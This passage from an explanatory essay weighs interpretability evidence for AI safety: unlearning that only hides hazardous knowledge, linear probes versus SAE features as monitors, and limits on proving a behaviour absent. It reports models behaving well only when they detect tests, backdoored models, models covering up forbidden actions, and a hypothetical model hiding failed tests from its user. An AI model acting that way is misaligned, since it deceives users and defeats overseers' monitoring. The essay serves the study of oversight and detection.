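The result shows that precise removal works when a precise location exists. Here one existed because the researchers forced the details into separate weights, which ordinary training doesn't require. So the result doesn't show that the single weight is the right unit in general, or that knowledge of chemistry, say, has a precise location in a commercial model.

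*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides some evidence on what happens between these extremes. It held the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods tested, models that represented the material to be forgotten more separately from the rest could forget it with less damage to what they were supposed to keep. So the separation in a model limits how well an edit can avoid collateral damage, whatever unit the editor uses.

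Evidence on dangerous knowledge is less encouraging. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that, after unlearning, some models scored close to 25% when choosing between answers labeled A to D, as if they were guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the full text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to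 their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again.

Those few dozen neurons show how a unit can be specific to the wrong thing. They were part of the mechanism that suppressed the answers, and the knowledge was elsewhere. The edit could still have scored very well on a test that checked only whether it was small and spared other abilities.

A better test is to try to recover the knowledge. 新智元 also describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then asked about others that couldn't be inferred from them. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its original level. Models that had lost the facts couldn't have answered.

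### Probes and features as monitors

A monitor's job is easier because it doesn't need to change anything. The simplest kind is a linear probe. Researchers collect labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and train a classifier to find the direction in a layer's activity that best separates them. A monitor can also use dictionary features. If the dictionary contains the concepts the model uses, a classifier based on a few features should ignore accidental patterns in the examples and do better on new data.

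In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea on Gemma 2 9B, using requests with harmful intent. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different collections, which disguised harmful requests in different ways. The test data also included prompts that only look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

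Their score was the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new data. No single feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together fit them well and also handled new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

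Part of the problem was the dictionary's reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues trained one probe on the full activity and another on the dictionary's reconstruction of it. Using the reconstruction lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new data. If the first probe put 1 pair in 1,000 in the wrong order on the new data, the second would get about 49 wrong. A developer who tested the monitor only on familiar data would have missed nearly all of this loss.

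Features did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of examples responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the dictionary contributed to the linear probe's excellent score.

Other comparisons mostly point in the same direction. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently help. Smith and colleagues also mention that Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, got better results from linear probes than from features. An Anthropic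 team, however, found features slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, apparently because its method took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

Samuel Marks, who had led the work on building circuits from features, objected to how the Google DeepMind team interpreted its result. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, because nothing guarantees that a classifier does best when it depends on only a few concepts. In his view, the fair test is to have a person look at the features and decide which ones the classifier may use.

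Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied in the same exchange that the team had also considered other failures and known defects of dictionaries. He added that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so it counts against features if a probe can detect that concept and they can't.

Both arguments have merit, but Nanda's is more relevant to a monitor. If the claim is that the monitor catches harmful requests, a method that catches fewer of them is worse, whatever the reason.

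Marks has a stronger argument about cases without labels. To train a probe for harmful requests, researchers only need examples of harmful requests. But they may also want to know whether a model gives the answer it represents as correct or the answer it predicts a person will believe. These are the same in most examples, so a probe trained on those examples could learn either. In the difficult cases, people can't tell which answer is right. Someone who can inspect the parts of the model might separate the two without labels for those cases. Another participant in the exchange doubted that this would happen often in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

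Neurons are a possible middle way. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without any labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. This suggests training a probe when good labels exist, and using neurons or features to look for things that nobody has labeled.

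An inactive feature is much weaker evidence than an active one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial data whose true features they knew. According to the published abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while capturing about 71% of the variation in the data. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but an SAE can capture most of the variation in its data and still lack the feature that a monitor needs.

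Success at detecting a behavior doesn't carry over to controlling it either. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off, in 16 models. They pushed the models' activity along a direction built in the same way as the simple probes Anthropic had earlier used to detect when such models were about to misbehave. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. Some pushes also damaged the models' written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests can miss, so those tests alone can't show that an intervention spares other abilities.

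### What the laboratories rely on

When laboratories assess their own models, they use internal evidence mostly to answer questions that arise from the models' behavior. An influential example is Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda cites in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model behaved well in tests for misalignment, but its outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested, so its good behavior might have depended on detecting the tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representations related to being tested, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

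Behavioral tests alone could hardly have settled this, because the model might also have recognized a more realistic test as a test. The internal intervention would also have meant little without behavioral evidence, since the researchers judged its effect by what the model then did.

In its 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a method that takes the whole activation vector as its unit instead of dividing it into parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One language model turns the vector into a written description, a second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude represented the situation as a test without saying so.

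This avoids choosing between neurons and features, but it introduces a new source of error. Training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, so a description could contain a false statement that happens to help the second model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to break models down completely. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

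A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at several levels of abstraction.

One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other reason is that when a model has attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do, investigators want to know what led to that decision, and the model's own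 account may be incomplete.

None of this work requires a complete list of the model's parts. Detecting one state or explaining one incident takes a good signal and a way to check it. The change in priorities is therefore reasonable, but it also means the laboratories aren't close to supporting the table's third claim, that nothing else in a model produces a given behavior.

### Why a specific set can't show absence

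Suppose a model hides failed software tests from its user in 900 of 1,000 conversations designed to elicit this behavior. Researchers find 100 neurons that seem to be responsible. When they ablate these neurons, the model hides failures in only 100 of the conversations, and its accuracy on every other task stays the same.

This is an excellent result by the standard of specificity. The ablation lowers the rate of the bad behavior by 80 percentage points and does no damage elsewhere, whereas the neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found had an average gap of less than 30 points. But a second route still produces the behavior in 10% of the conversations, which would mean 100,000 failures in a million similar conversations. A monitor that covers only the 100 neurons could miss all of them.

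Arora and colleagues use a measure that catches this problem, called completeness:

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Here m is how strongly the model shows the behavior, and a perfect circuit scores 0. If ablating everything lowers the rate of hidden failures to zero, the 100 neurons score (10 − 0)/(90 − 0), or 0.11. This score measures how much of the behavior remains after the ablation, while specificity measures the effect on other tasks, so a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on the other.

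Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the model never hides failures. Suppose the researchers keep adding neurons until the model hides none in the 1,000 conversations. If it actually hid failures in 0.3% of conversations, they would still get this result about 5% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So they can't confidently rule out a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million. The calculation also assumes that future conversations resemble the test conversations, which is least likely when someone is trying to provoke the behavior.

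Large units have the opposite problem. A set of every MLP block is complete only because it contains almost everything, so ablating it would stop the model from hiding failures but also from writing sensible sentences.

Studies of "safety neurons" show that a search can easily miss part of a mechanism. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that copying the activity of about 5% of neurons from a safer version of a model was enough to restore over 90% of the model's safe behavior. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (2025) used another method and found that safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters, differ between languages and lie mostly in attention layers.

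The percentages aren't comparable, since one is a share of neurons and the other a share of parameters. A search limited to MLP neurons would miss most of what the second study found, and a search in English could miss neurons that matter in Chinese. Neither study can show that a model's safety depends only on the units it found.

The more convincing way to argue that a behavior is absent is to remove the known route to it and then try hard to produce it again, with new prompts, other languages and further training. Each failed attempt makes the claim a little stronger. These attempts test the behavior of the whole model, and the units are mainly useful for deciding where to look.

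### Will the mechanism hold on new inputs?

Components are a less safe basis for the fourth claim than they may look. The same ones recur across most examples of a task, but many of them serve every task, so their recurrence is weak evidence that they do the same job on a new input. Few neurons recur, so a neuron circuit found on one set of examples may share little with the circuit found on the next set.

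A better test is to predict the effect of an intervention before running it. If a direction carries the user's harmful intent, for example, removing it should make the model treat a new harmful request like a harmless one, but should not affect how it handles a request for a recipe. Researchers can write down both predictions and test them on kinds of input that were not used to find the direction. This kind of test showed that circuits transferred only one way between variants of a task, a difference that overlap had missed.

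Companies also keep training their models after release, and a mechanism found in one version may not exist in the next. Neurons have a practical advantage here because researchers can compare neuron 2,760 in layer 28 directly before and after fine-tuning, while a dictionary trained on the old version may no longer fit the new one.

Shone and Dunlap made such comparisons with models deliberately trained to have hidden flaws, including backdoors. Fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors. Such comparisons can help detect a change, but a neuron with the same number isn't guaranteed to have the same role, so the safety evidence still needs to be collected again.

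### Which kind of evidence should carry the most weight?

The case for fine units has become stronger. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Goodfire, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize concisely. Neurons are a good choice for finding out what an unlearning method or fine-tuning changed. But a safety argument has to address the behavior that neurons don't account for, and their specificity doesn't help with that.

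Whole layers and blocks are more stable, and there are few enough of them to list in full. They can support modest claims, such as the claim that a monitor had access to everything that passed through a layer. But an argument based on them can't establish that an edit is precise, because a block that matters for a dangerous ability usually matters for many harmless ones too.

Subspaces look best for monitoring and perhaps for editing, partly because the linear probe worked on new data. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* provides another reason. It found that the neurons linked to safe behavior overlapped heavily with those linked to helpfulness, but the two behaviors needed different patterns of activity in the same neurons. Deleting these neurons would harm both behaviors, while a change along the right direction might affect only one, much as a rotation separated two tasks in recurrent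 networks. But a flexible search can also return a direction that the model hardly uses, so a subspace needs tests on new data and a damage test before anyone relies on it.

Agreement between units or methods strengthens a safety argument if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous cases get past both. But if they were trained on the same flawed labels, they may miss the same 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. A probe and a dictionary trained on the same layer are likely to fail in some of the same cases, probably more than a probe and a test of the model's behavior would.

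Behavior is the most direct evidence, because people care about what a model does, not which neurons it uses. Testing the whole model also doesn't require choosing a unit. However, a model may behave differently when it represents the situation as a test, and it may retain knowledge that a good score doesn't reveal. Internal evidence has been most useful so far in these cases.

A safety argument should therefore probably start with behavior and use internal evidence to challenge it. A probe that fires while the written answer looks innocent is a good reason to investigate, and so is an unlearned fact that still gets the highest probability. A monitor that detects nothing is a much weaker reason for reassurance, particularly if it covers only a small set of neurons or features.
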